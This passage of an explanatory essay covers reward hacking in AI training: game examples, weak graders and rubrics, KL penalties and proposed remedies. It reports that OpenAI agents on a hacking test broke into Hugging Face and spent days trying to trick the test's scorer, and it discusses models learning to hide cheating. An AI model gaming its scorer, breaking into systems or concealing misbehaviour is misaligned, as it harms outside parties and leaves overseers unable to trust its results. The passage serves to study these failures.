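A more serious case came to light a month later. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to trick its scorer into accepting the results. He was one of three investigators who spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's full report (2026). It is not yet clear whether earlier rewards caused this behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular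 reinforcement-learning runs reinforced it.

### The argument from games to advanced AI

Researchers have long treated failures in games as a warning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues described a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and so switches off its vision. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments became more complex. The argument is that designers always leave something out of a reward, and a more capable agent is better at exploiting the omission. Pan and colleagues later found some support for the claim about capability in their simulated traffic, where only the larger networks learned to block the slip road.

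Even well-funded companies train language models with rewards that omit or underweight important qualities. DeepSeek's reward left out language, and the medical rubrics gave little weight to accuracy. The evidence on the effect of capability is less consistent. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader experiment with models twice and nearly five times as large, and the share of undeserved credit rose by about the same amount at all three sizes.

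Advanced agents with access to a computer may also be able to reach the program that calculates their score, whereas the boat in CoastRunners could change its score only by playing the game. Their true objective is harder to check as well. Anyone watching the boat could see that it wasn't finishing the race, but judging a medical answer takes an expert.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reward hacking often occurs because developers reduce a complex aim to a single number. It recommends separate signals for different qualities, including rubrics. Results from Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that dividing the reward into many criteria is not enough if those criteria omit something important.

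### Does the model want reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, and that the resulting policy need not aim to get reward. If he is right, it would be a mistake to predict an advanced system's behaviour by asking what would maximise its reward function. The CoinRun agents support his argument, since they kept moving right when this no longer earned them reward.

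But an agent can hack its reward without wanting reward. The boat learned to circle the lagoon because each target it hit made circling more probable, and this required no concept of a score. Turner's argument is also little reason to expect an agent to behave well, since the CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal under a correct reward.

The cheating that METR observed is compatible with either view. A model that exploits a test it has never seen may have learned to pursue high scores in general, or it may have learned habits, such as looking for hidden tests, that earned reward in training and that it now applies wherever they fit. To tell these apart, researchers would need experiments like the one with the moved coin, in which following the habits and pursuing the score lead to different actions.

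### Does pretraining supply the missing rules?

Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing before they receive any reward, so they may already have learned most of what the reward leaves out. Self-play driving agents have no information about people until a designer adds rules or recorded driving. Half an hour of human driving had a similar effect on these agents, which began to keep larger gaps without any reward for doing so.

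There is good evidence that language models rewarded for outcomes rely heavily on abilities learned in pretraining. R1-Zero learned to solve most AIME problems from only two simple rewards, although its reasoning was hard to read. Guo and colleagues attribute its success partly to abilities already present in the pretrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues cite experiments in which models improved substantially even when the reward was spurious, so the improvement must have come largely from what the models had already learned.

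But further training can weaken these conventions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone reduced the share of the model's answers that were harmless from 69% to 39%. DeepSeek's smaller model became less consistent in its language the longer it trained without the language term in its reward.

Developers can slow this erosion with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model, as the anchor did for the self-play cars. DeepSeek gave this penalty a small weight of 0.001. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps, about 25 times in R1-Zero's training. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed but did not keep it close to the conventions it began with.

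### Can developers patch the faults?

A third objection is that developers find these faults and correct them. The language term stopped the language mixing with little loss in performance, and rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better than adjusting the weight on brevity. Better graders also helped, but GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, and developers still use weak graders partly for that reason.

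Researchers have proposed remedies that require fewer resources. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same list for long. *RubricArmor* instead finds and repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, and notes that methods like dropout leave those defects in place. However, dropout cannot add a missing criterion, and repairs are limited to defects that a person or program has found.

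Another option is to stop training before the hacking does much harm. In the medical run with the weak grader, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward was still rising, so it did not reveal the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning signal that needs no outside judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and peaked within 100 steps of them in all four main runs.

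Changing the instructions may also reduce cheating. METR believes that the wording of a task and the surrounding prompt can affect how often a model cheats, but its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't measure the effect.

All these patches work only if someone notices the fault, and penalising visible cheating during training could also teach a model to hide it. OpenAI does not train its models to make their written reasoning look better, which reduces the pressure on them to conceal their intentions. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have shown up too. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since an outside tester could not tell whether the model had stopped misbehaving or got better at hiding it.
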